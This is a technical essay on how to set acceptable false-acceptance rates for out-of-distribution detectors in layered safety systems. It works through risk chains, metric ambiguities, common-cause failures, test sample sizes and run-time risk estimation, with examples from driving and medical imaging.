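# Acceptable residual false-acceptance rates for out-of-distribution detectors in layered safety systems

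## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what surrounds it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input resembles the data on which engineers trained and tested a machine-learning model. When the input looks too unfamiliar, the detector rejects it, and the system stops, asks a person or switches to a simpler method instead of acting on the model's answer. Developers put OOD detectors into vehicles, medical software and language-model services because a model that is accurate on one kind of input may not be accurate on another. Every detector accepts some unfamiliar inputs, and the share it accepts is its false-acceptance rate. The highest safe rate depends mostly on the system around the detector, since other checks may still catch a wrong answer before it causes an accident.

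### From a confident mistake to a rejection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class, and a function named softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cat}}} + e^{z_{\text{dog}}}}$$

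The formula has no term for "neither", so it divides all the probability for the aeroplane picture between cat and dog. If the picture happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs, the split can be very uneven. A gap of 4.6 between the two raw scores is enough to give cat 99%. That is the probability of a cat assuming the picture shows either a cat or a dog, and a system that ignores this assumption will act as if the picture almost certainly shows a cat.

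An out-of-distribution detector lets a system reject unfamiliar inputs. It computes an unfamiliarity score *u(x)* for each input and compares it with a threshold *τ*. The system accepts the input if *u(x)* is at or below *τ* and otherwise rejects it. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) gives the same rule with the sign reversed, so that high scores mean the input is familiar. Most of the research concerns how to compute the score.

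The score that takes the least compute reuses the model's own confidence, treating a low top probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists variants based on the spread of the probabilities or on the raw scores used to compute them. Distance scores use the model's features, the list of numbers a network computes from an image just before it picks a class. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the nearest class's cloud of training points, allowing for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. Reconstruction scores need a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress familiar images and rebuild them. Designers hope it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly, and they use the size of the difference between the original and rebuilt images as the score.

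None of these works well on all inputs. According to *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), confidence scores do well on inputs near the boundary between known classes and badly on inputs far from anything in the training data, while distance scores do badly near the boundary. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used a distance score to pick out dogs. A randomly chosen dog got a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar image about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

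Training the model with an extra class for "anything else" solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues also tried this, using keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach answers the wrong question. A safety engineer need not go that far to accept that tuning will not remove the remaining errors. There is theoretical support for this too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites proofs that no method can learn to detect unknown inputs in general without assuming something about how they relate to the known ones or restricting the models it considers.

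### Two errors, and papers that swap their names

A detector makes a false acceptance when it lets an unknown input through, and a false rejection when it refuses a familiar one. As rates:

$$\text{false-acceptance rate} = P(u(x) \le \tau \mid x \text{ unknown})$$

$$\text{false-rejection rate} = P(u(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ familiar})$$

The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates depend on the same threshold. Lowering it makes the detector stricter, so fewer unknown inputs get through but the system refuses more familiar ones. In an example from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a network trained on handwritten digits receives pictures of clothing. Some of the clothing gets very low uncertainty and some of the digits get high uncertainty, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. A detector that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, so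 that rate is meaningful only when reported with the corresponding false-rejection rate.

Researchers usually fix the false-rejection rate and report the false-acceptance rate. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unknown inputs it also accepts. This share is called FPR95, and for confidence scores Li and colleagues found an average above 60%. The 95% figure is a research convention and would be an odd choice for many products. A camera system that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 5% of them raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Its builders would have to loosen the threshold, which lets more unknown inputs through, or make the system wait for several rejections in a row, which delays its response.

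The name FPR95 is also ambiguous. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and what counts as a false positive depends on which class the researchers call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, treats familiar inputs as positive, so an accepted unknown is a false positive. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret camera and sensor data, counts a rejected bad input as a true positive, so an accepted one is a false negative. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats unknown samples as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified, which, taken literally, would make the rate 5% for every detector.

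While building a ship classifier for an autonomous vessel, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found that researchers in the field cite one another's results and switch between two opposite calculations of FPR95 without explanation (*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, 2023). Under one calculation, an FPR95 of 20% means that 20% of unknown inputs get through while the detector refuses 5% of familiar ones. Under the other, it means that 5% of unknown inputs get through while the detector refuses 20% of familiar ones. The biometrics terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the ambiguity.

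### Three meanings of "unknown"

People use "unknown" or "out-of-distribution" for three kinds of input that only partly overlap: inputs unlike the training data, inputs outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system, and inputs that the model gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review by safety researchers at the University of York, includes a diagram that helps distinguish them. W is everything the system could encounter in the world. Inside W is C, the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the engineers specify that the system works and claim that it is safe. Inside C is M, the part of the domain that the model covers, and M contains gaps labelled B. The review's example is a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market.

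| Region | What it contains | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| W outside C | Inputs outside the operating domain | A Chinese traffic sign |
| C outside M | Inputs inside the domain that the training data covers too thinly | A rare sign with only a few training images |
| B, inside M | Inputs the model should handle but failed to learn | A sign the model missed because the training settings favoured the best overall score |

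Comparing inputs with the training data gives a detector good reason to reject the Chinese sign, some reason to reject the rare one, and much less reason to reject a sign in B if the training set contained similar images. Hodge and colleagues still class B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, which shows how much the term's meaning can vary.

Leaving the operating domain is a separate event from encountering an input unlike the training data, and it can call for a separate detector. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish whether the car is on a freeway, and a camera can check for darkness, fog or rain. Neither check will detect a new type of vehicle on a sunny freeway. The car is still well inside its operating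 domain, but the training data contain no such vehicle. The report therefore recommends an operating-domain detector for the system and a novelty detector for each learned component, and says that errors should be expected from both.

Whether the model answers wrongly is a separate question from whether the input is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues relay the case of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings can make such a model highly uncertain, though ceiling colour has nothing to do with collisions. Errors on familiar inputs are common too. In a survey by Ferreira and colleagues, the best classifier got about 9% of ordinary test images wrong on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it catches. In an earlier benchmark, Ferreira and other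 colleagues found that most detectors built to spot unfamiliar inputs produced many misses and many false alarms at that task.

That argument seems right for safety, and it changes how to interpret a false-acceptance rate. The rate includes some unknown inputs that would have done no harm and omits every familiar input that the model gets wrong, so two detectors with the same rate can leave quite different amounts of danger.

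### The layers around the detector

A layer is any check or fallback that can still prevent harm after another has failed. The usual layers apply in a rough order, from before an input arrives to the moment the machine acts.

The first layer is limits on use. For example, an operator may run a vehicle only on certain roads, in daylight, and below a certain speed. This is the only layer that reduces how many unknown inputs the system receives, and it works only as well as the operator or the operating-domain detector enforces it.

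The OOD detector comes next. Ferreira and colleagues find that simple statistical checks on the raw image are good at catching sensor defects and changes in light or weather. The same checks tend to miss new kinds of object. Scores that use the model's features are more useful for those, but they take more computation.

Another possible layer is a check on the model's own uncertainty. The simplest check uses the confidence score again. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation, runs the same input through the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. An ensemble measures how much the answers vary across several separately trained networks. If the detector already relies on the model's confidence, though, the detector and the uncertainty check are one layer, and counting them as two overstates the protection.

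Rule checks don't depend on whether an input is familiar, so they can also catch errors on ordinary inputs. One monitor in the survey flags objects that flicker, because a real car does not vanish and reappear between successive video frames. Other researchers translated rules from the highway code into logical statements that software can test while the vehicle drives.

An independent sensor or a second model gives a different view of the same scene. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show that the camera software has misjudged the shape of the road, and a second camera can detect an object that the first one missed. These checks work for geometry, but a lidar cannot determine which speed limit a sign shows.

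A person, such as a driver, a remote operator or a doctor, comes after the automatic checks, and the fallback comes last. The fallback may be an emergency stop, a simpler controller that does not use the learned component, or a gentler response. For example, the National Academies report considers a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, and recommends that the vehicle slow down and move closer, because the system may recognise the object at shorter range.

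Stacking layers can work well. The survey describes an aircraft-taxiing experiment in which Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors around a neural network. On their test data, the monitoring system kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. This result covers one task and one data set, and the monitors used several sensors and conventional image processing as well as a reconstruction score. Layers that fail for the same reason protect much less. Thick fog, for example, can degrade the camera image, the detector and the uncertainty estimate together. Engineers cannot simply multiply the layers' separate failure rates when such common-cause failures are possible.

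### Why the fallback and the safety case matter

A rejection makes a system safer only if the fallback is less dangerous than acting on the model's answer. Most studies of monitors don't examine what the machine does after the monitor raises a flag. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A simpler controller would often be better, but they note that one is hard to build for a vehicle that depends on learned vision to locate anything.

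False rejections therefore also carry risk. If a car brakes hard because of an odd shadow and the car behind hits it, the detector caused the accident. Tightening the threshold reduces harm from missed unknowns but increases harm from needless fallbacks, and past some point it adds more harm than it removes. Hodge and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms gradually make operators distrust the system. For such reasons, Guérin and colleagues, in other work that the survey covers, proposed judging a monitor by three system-level quantities: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation it prevents.

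A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To build one, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set requirements for each component. Tests and analyses must then show that the components meet those requirements under stated assumptions about the environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, follows this pattern and requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Hodge and colleagues add that the argument must stay valid in service, so the system has to monitor for conditions that would violate the argument's assumptions.

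Hodge and colleagues want the detector to have a requirement that developers can measure, and they suggest the form "a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%". They give no values for X and Y, which have to come from the particular system. They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a level of safety, because a component that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to cause serious hazards.

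Even with X and Y filled in, the evidence for them is limited by the test data. To measure a false-acceptance rate, engineers need a collection of unknown inputs. Once they have one, they will usually want to train on it, as the National Academies report observes, and then its contents are no longer unknown. The standard practice is to hold some novel inputs back from training and test the detector on those. The measured rate applies to novel inputs encountered in service only if the held-back inputs resemble them, and nobody can check that before the system is deployed.

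## From a false-acceptance rate to a risk of harm

Hodge and colleagues leave the permitted false-acceptance rate blank for each system's builders to fill in. One way to choose the rate is to decide how often the system may cause harm and work backwards. An unknown input does harm only if the system meets it, the detector accepts it, the model gives a dangerous answer, and every later layer fails to stop the result. The rate of harm is therefore the rate of encounters multiplied by the chance of each later step.

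### The chain

$$h = \lambda \times a \times d \times m$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Encounters with unknown inputs | 0.01 per hour |
| a | False-acceptance rate of the detector | 5% |
| d | Chance that the model's answer is dangerous, given that the detector accepted the input | 20% |
| m | Chance that all later layers fail, given a dangerous answer to an accepted input | 10% |

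The example values are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic. Their product is 0.00001, or one harmful event in 100,000 hours of use. If the builders can tolerate only one in 10 million hours, the system is 100 times too dangerous. Suppose they improve nothing but the detector. Then

$$a = \frac{10^{-7}}{0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.0005$$

and the detector may accept 0.05% of unknown inputs, or one in 2,000. For comparison, the confidence scores that Li and colleagues examined accepted more than 60% on average. The builders could instead leave the detector at 5% and get the later layers to fail in 0.1% of cases, or confine the machine to places where it meets an unknown input once in 10,000 hours. They could also split the work, with a detector at 0.5% and later layers that fail 1% of the time. Nobody can call 5% acceptable, or 0.05%, without knowing the other three numbers.

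Car engineers already use a similar chain under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any part of the car breaking, for example when the camera software misreads a scene. The appendices of *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) set out the calculation. The engineer starts with a tolerated rate of harm and divides it by the chance that dangerous behaviour happens where it can hurt someone, the chance that nobody can control it, and the chance that the injury is severe enough to count. The result is the tolerated rate of dangerous behaviour. The appendices also split that rate into how often a trigger occurs and how likely the car is to misbehave when it does, which gives the same chain as above if the trigger is an unknown input.

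The standard doesn't require any of this, though. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that its binding clauses let a manufacturer assess every risk qualitatively.

### Why separate averages give the wrong answer

Putze and colleagues also find mistakes in the standard's worked example that engineers could easily repeat with a detector. In the example, some probabilities depend only on the previous step when they should depend on all earlier steps. The example also covers only one route to harm, although several can lead to the same injury. In Putze and colleagues' own illustration, a car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely because its sensors do not detect the load properly, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Ice can hit the car either way, so an engineer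 has to add the two routes' contributions to the risk.

Both mistakes matter when a detector is better at some kinds of unknown input than at others. Suppose 90% of a vehicle's unknown inputs are unusual weather and 10% are new kinds of object. The detector accepts 1% of the weather cases and 41% of the new objects, an average of 5%. The model's answers are dangerous in 5% of the weather cases and 50% of the new-object cases, an average of 9.5%. Putting those two averages into the chain, with the other factors as before, gives about 5 harmful events per million hours. Calculating the harmful events for weather and new objects separately, then adding them, gives about 21.

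The gap arises because the inputs that get past the detector are mostly the ones the model handles worst. The correct value for *d* is the share of dangerous answers among accepted inputs, which is 42%. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) move in this direction in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* by judging a detector on the loss of accuracy it prevents instead of the number of unknown scans it catches.

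The encounter rate λ is probably the hardest factor to estimate. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), training data carry no information about the share of inputs that will be unknown in use, and that share could be almost anything. Builders have to measure it in trials or in service. They also can't simply reuse a rate from another product, because what a machine encounters depends partly on its own decisions. Putze and colleagues note that a car meets more trucks if its software prefers motorways or can only drive behind another vehicle. A change to the route planner could therefore raise the risk from an unchanged detector.

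Some harm will occur in ways that nobody listed. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, reserve part of the tolerated crash rate for such harm. They suggest basing the reserve on a US government list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% uncovered. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated driving. That assumption is optimistic for unknown inputs, because a learned model can fail at things that no human driver finds difficult.

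### Counting encounters instead of frames

Researchers usually measure a false-acceptance rate per image, but harm usually comes from a run of errors, so the per-image rate can't go straight into the chain. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic pulls out in front of another vehicle if its software misses that vehicle over several frames and registers the road as clear. Their safety-case template therefore defines dangerous patterns of error, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. The crash rate is then the rate of left turns and similar situations, times the chance of a dangerous pattern, times the chance that the pattern ends in a crash.

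How to calculate the chance of a pattern of errors from the errors in single frames depends on what causes them. Salay and colleagues contrast rain with a shiny car. Rain disturbs each frame differently, so the errors can be close to independent. If an oncoming car's shiny paint causes an error in one frame, it will keep causing errors in the frames that follow.

The same false-acceptance rate per frame can produce very different failure rates per encounter. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, an unknown object stays in view for three seconds, and the detector accepts 5% of frames showing unknown objects. If the vehicle stops at the first rejection, the detector fails only when it accepts all 30 frames. With independent frames, the probability of that is 0.05 to the power of 30, which is effectively zero. If the object's appearance instead determines whether the detector accepts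 every frame or none, the probability is 5%. If a single accepted frame is enough to make the vehicle act wrongly, a detector with independent frames fails in 79% of encounters.

So the same 5% false-acceptance rate per frame can mean failures in almost no encounters or in most of them. The chain requires the rate per encounter, which engineers have to measure on whole sequences with the rule for combining frames switched on.

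### When layers fail together

The last factor, *m*, usually covers several layers. Multiplying their failure rates gives the correct value only if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others. Two layers that each miss 5% of dangerous answers would then let through 0.25% of them.

Suppose a tenth of each layer's misses come from a common cause, such as thick fog, that defeats both layers at once. The shared cause lets through a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%. The remaining misses, 4.5% for each layer, still coincide by chance:

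$$0.005 + 0.045^2 \approx 0.007$$

Together, the two layers let through about 0.7%, nearly three times as much as two independent layers would. A third layer with the same weakness would cut the part due to chance from 0.2% to about 0.01%, but the 0.5% due to the shared weakness would remain. Past a certain point, adding a check that works in fog therefore reduces the total far more than adding another camera-based check, which has almost no effect.

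Layers can also fail together without a single event that disables both. Suppose it rains a tenth of the time, and each layer misses 32% in the rain and 2% in dry weather, which again averages 5%. If the two layers fail independently within each kind of weather, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.32² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 1.1%, over all weather. This is more than four times the 0.25% that comes from multiplying the averages.

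Knowing the weather at the time removes this error, and *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) takes roughly this approach to estimating risk while a vehicle is running. It multiplies the frequency of a threat, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, by the failure probability of each barrier against it, on the stated assumption that no barriers share a cause of failure. The probabilities change with current conditions. In the paper's simulated car, the first barrier is a camera-based network whose success rate depends on camera faults and on the output of an out-of-distribution detector. The second is a radar-based emergency brake, which gets worse in heavy rain. Across 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. But when conditions are unknown, the formula averages the barriers before and after the loss of control separately, which omits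 any effect that the weather has on both.

ISO 21448 lets manufacturers set easier test targets for redundant channels. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this requires either an analysis showing that the channels fail independently or a statistical model of how their failures are related. The analysis requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals. They add that building a second, fully independent channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

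If the detector and a later uncertainty check both rely on the model's confidence, they are one layer and should have one percentage in the chain.

### Risk grows with use

A false-acceptance rate of 5% sounds like a detector that nearly always works. Over *n* independent unknown inputs, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

If a detector falsely accepts 5% of unknown inputs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is 92%. A vehicle that meets one unknown input every 100 hours takes about 5,000 hours to meet 50, but a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles takes about five. A person trying to get past a language model's filter can submit as many inputs as they like.

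*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the standard formula 1 − e^(−*ht*) to convert a hazard rate *h* into the chance of at least one event in time *t*. At one harmful event per 100,000 hours, a single vehicle has about a 10% chance of causing one in 10,000 hours, and a fleet that drives a million hours a year would cause ten a year on average. At the stricter target of one per 10 million hours, the same fleet would average one a decade.

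These calculations assume that encounters are independent, which may not hold for a fleet running identical software. If a new type of road vehicle comes on the market and the detector accepts it, every car in the fleet will accept it. Failures can then cluster even if the long-run average stays the same, which leaves less time to notice the first one and fix the problem before more follow.

*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) argues that average risk is the wrong thing to manage, because one incident with an unknown input can be enough to undermine trust in a model, and an average over many ordinary inputs hides it. The paper proposes using the expected maximum risk instead, which is the worst loss to expect, on average, within a limited number of inputs.

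The importance of false acceptances can depend on whether we measure the average loss or the worst loss, and over how many inputs. In an invented example, an ordinary mistake causes a loss of 1 and a falsely accepted unknown input causes a loss of 100. The model gets 1% of familiar inputs wrong, one input in 10,000 is unknown, and the detector accepts 5% of the unknown inputs. The average loss per input is 0.01 from familiar inputs and 0.0005 from unknown ones, so familiar mistakes contribute 20 times as much. Over 1,000 inputs, the expected worst loss is about 1.5, and the detector is still a minor concern. Over a million inputs, we expect about five false acceptances, and the worst loss will almost certainly be 100.

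In Vasiliuk's theory, the importance of detection also depends on the rate of unknown inputs and the number of inputs the model processes. The theory distinguishes cases where a detector is essential from cases where it is redundant. On popular computer-vision benchmarks, Vasiliuk found that errors on familiar inputs often accounted for most of the overall risk, so once the detector is good enough, it is better to work on improving the model itself.

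The measure's weakness is that it stops rising once the worst possible loss is almost certain. If the example runs for 100 million inputs, the worst loss will almost certainly be 100 whether the detector accepts 5% of unknown inputs or 0.05%, even though the first detector causes about 500 failures of that size and the second about five. A company that one scandal would ruin has good reason to use the maximum, but a regulator who counts injuries needs the average rate, which seems the better basis for a limit for most physical machines.

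### How many tests a rate requires

Suppose engineers want to show that a detector accepts at most a share *p* of unknown inputs. They test it on *n* unknown inputs and it rejects them all. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, they need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

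A limit of 5% takes 59 tests with no misses, and a limit of 0.05% takes about 6,000. If the plan allows one miss, these numbers rise to 93 and about 9,500. The engineers have to choose the plan before testing. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a driving test after it has failed, since that gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. The engineers should instead change the system and begin a new test. This is expensive for a detector because each new test needs fresh unknown inputs.

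The confidence level is a choice too. ISO 21448 sets no minimum, and its example uses 67%. At that level, 22 tests without a false acceptance would be enough to show that a detector meets a 5% limit, and a detector with a false-acceptance rate of exactly 5% would pass about one time in three.

Testing each link of the chain separately takes far less work than testing the whole chain. To show directly that a vehicle causes at most one harmful event in 10 million hours, engineers would have to drive it for 30 million hours without one. But the chance of error grows with the number of estimates. If each of the four estimates has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 20%. To keep the total at 5%, each estimate can have only a 1.25% chance of error, which raises the test for the 0.05% detector from about 6,000 inputs to about 8,800.

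Engineers can run fewer tests if they assume more about the classifier's scores. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) use the scores themselves instead of just counting passes and failures. They assume that the scores for one class follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and spread, and calculate the fraction of the distribution on the wrong side of the threshold. In a simulation with 200 test points, they estimated a failure rate of about 2.7%. After they allowed for uncertainty in the mean and spread, the upper bound was 7.3%, nearly three times the estimate.

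The same method could be applied to a detector's unfamiliarity scores, but the assumption seems doubtful there. Very low false-acceptance rates depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a test set has few or no examples. Even on a standard breast-cancer data set, Günther and Liggesmeyer found that the scores for benign samples failed a test for normality, though those for malignant samples passed.

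This arithmetic also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of the unknown inputs met in use. Sixty photographs of one overturned lorry amount to little more than one test. The mix of inputs matters too. If a detector accepts 1% of weather changes and 20% of new objects, its false-acceptance rate is 2.9% on a test set with nine weather changes for every new object, but 10.5% in a place where the two are equally common. Running more tests with the original mix would not reveal this difference.

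Collecting more familiar data does not make up for this either. Detection in general needs some further assumption, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that assuming familiar and unknown inputs never overlap is not always enough. Engineers therefore have to use knowledge of the machine's surroundings to argue that the test set resembles real use, and this argument is usually the weakest part of the case for a very low false-acceptance rate.

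### Estimating the risk while the system runs

The share of unknown inputs can change from week to week, so a figure fixed at design time may go out of date. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) recalculate the figure during operation from the detector's output. They use an event tree, a diagram used in nuclear and aerospace engineering in which each branch is a possible next event with a probability. Their tree branches first on whether the input is unknown, then on whether the detector flags it, then on whether the model is right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome. Adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in a correct answer gives the model's expected accuracy.

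The share of inputs that the detector rejects is a biased guide to the share that is unknown, since some rejections are false and some unknowns slip through. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues correct for both errors. If *t* is the share of recent inputs that the detector rejected, *a* its false-acceptance rate and *r* its false-rejection rate, the estimated share of unknown inputs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{t - r}{1 - a - r}$$

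For example, suppose a detector with a false-acceptance rate of 30% and a false-rejection rate of 5% rejects 18% of recent inputs. Then 20% of the inputs are probably unknown, because (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20. The method keeps a running window of recent verdicts. A shorter window registers changes faster but gives a noisier estimate.

The formula also shows why a weak detector is little use here. When *a* and *r* add up to nearly one, the denominator is close to zero and the correction greatly magnifies small errors in *t*. Across the five image collections in the study, the best detectors had balanced accuracies between 0.61 and 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unknowns rejected and the share of familiar inputs accepted. The correction multiplies an error in *t* by 1.25 at a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and by about 4.5 at 0.61.

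To test the method, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained networks on images from some settings and treated images from other settings as unknown. They used several collections, including wildlife photographs from different camera traps and colonoscopy images from different hospitals. Accuracy fell sharply on the unknown images, from 91% to 31% for the wildlife photographs. They then simulated streams of inputs with various shares of unknowns and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The usual practice is to assume that accuracy in service equals accuracy on familiar test images. This gave much larger errors when unknown inputs were common, often by a factor of ten or more, but the new method was generally no better when unknown inputs were rare.

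That last result limits the method's use in a machine with a strict risk target. The vehicle in the worked example meets one unknown input in 100 hours. If the encounter lasts three seconds, unknown inputs make up about one frame in 120,000, so an error of 0.01 in their estimated share is more than a thousand times the share itself. The method suits places where unknown inputs can become common, such as a hospital that has just bought a different scanner.

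Some unknown images are also much harder for the model than others. The colonoscopy model, which marks polyps in the image, was right on 87% of familiar test images, but on 71%, 74% and 33% of images in three unfamiliar collections. The tree has a single branch for unknown inputs, with one accuracy figure, so its estimate is only as good as the match between the unknown images used for calibration and those that turn up in use. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest splitting the branch by expected accuracy.

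Other run-time methods account for more of the surroundings. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, feed current environmental conditions into a network of conditional probabilities for an automated parking system. They build the network from a hazard analysis, fault trees and the model's uncertainty. The network estimates expected performance and how far to trust that estimate.

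### What false rejections cost

The chain so far leaves out the harm done by needless fallbacks. If the system has *F* encounters with familiar inputs per hour, wrongly rejects a share *r* of them, and causes harm in a share *q* of the needless fallbacks, the total becomes

$$h = \lambda a d m + F r q$$

Suppose the vehicle has 100 familiar encounters an hour and its detector wrongly rejects 1% of them, each time triggering a needless emergency stop. If one such stop in a million injures someone, these stops cause one injury per million hours, ten times the total target of one per 10 million hours. If the builders allocate half the target to needless stops, the detector may wrongly reject only 0.05% of familiar encounters. That leaves half the target for unknown inputs, which lowers the permitted false-acceptance rate from 0.05% to 0.025%.

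Few detectors could meet both limits. If the scores of familiar and unknown inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the curves' centres would have to be nearly seven standard deviations apart. A detector that accepts 60% of unknown inputs when it accepts 95% of familiar ones separates the centres by about 1.4 standard deviations. A gentler fallback helps much more than a slightly better score. If the vehicle slows down instead of stopping, and slowing down injures someone once in 100 million times, the same half of the target permits a false-rejection rate of 5%.

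ISO 21448 gives a worked example of such a limit for a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, where the hazard is a collision from behind. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example requires that the braking system cause unintended braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit comes from traffic statistics and is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions. The comparison is strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a crash, but it is also lenient because automatic braking can't prevent every rear-end collision and so has less benefit to set against the harm.

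When harm can be expressed in money, the best balance can be calculated directly. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assigned illustrative monetary values to the outcomes of their polyp system, based largely on US health-cost figures.

| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The model finds the polyp correctly | $635 |
| A clinician steps in, and the model would have been wrong | $1,905 |
| A clinician steps in, and the model would have been right | $1,955 |
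| The model fails and nobody steps in | $6,735 |

Calling the clinician costs $1,320 more than letting the model's answer stand if that answer is correct, and saves $4,830 if it is wrong. Rejecting an image, which means calling the clinician, therefore saves money on average when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds about 21%. The model was wrong about 13% of the time on familiar images, so rejecting them at random wastes money, but it was wrong more than a quarter of the time on every unfamiliar collection, so rejecting those images saves money on average.

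Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues set the highest tolerable cost at $1,925, roughly the price of always calling a clinician. Adding a detector raised the share of unknown images at which the system exceeded that cost from about 40% to about 90%. They also found that improving the detector saved more than improving the model by the same amount. These results depend on the prices used. If a missed polyp cost more, calling the clinician would be justified at a lower chance of error.

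The 21% refers to the chance that the model is wrong for any reason, and an unfamiliarity score is only indirect evidence of that. A builder who wants the least harmful mix of errors should also use evidence about mistakes on familiar inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes a simple method that uses one score to tell unknown inputs from familiar ones and another to spot likely misclassifications. In its experiments, combining the two scores consistently worked better than the leading detection methods of the time.

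## Image benchmarks: how many unknown inputs get through

Engineers need a false-acceptance rate to estimate the risk of harm, and most published rates come from tests on still photographs. The best detectors now accept about 1% of unknown images in the easiest test sets and more than half in the hardest. A product's rate depends on the unknown inputs it receives, the network its detector is built on, and the threshold its builders set.

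### How a benchmark produces a rate

A benchmark consists of a set of familiar images and several sets of unknown ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the enlarged OpenOOD suite. In its main test, the familiar images belong to the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. The network trains on 1.2 million of them, and another 45,000 serve as familiar test images. The unknown images that resemble the familiar ones (near-OOD) come from two sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 other categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The very different unknowns (far-OOD) come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The suite also reserves 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning detectors before the test.

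Zhang and colleagues defined "similar" unknowns differently across benchmarks. For small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny photographs, they sorted the unknowns by content, so other everyday objects count as similar and digits as very different. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its unknown sets by how difficult detectors found them. A high false-acceptance rate on ImageNet's similar unknowns is therefore partly a result of this grouping.

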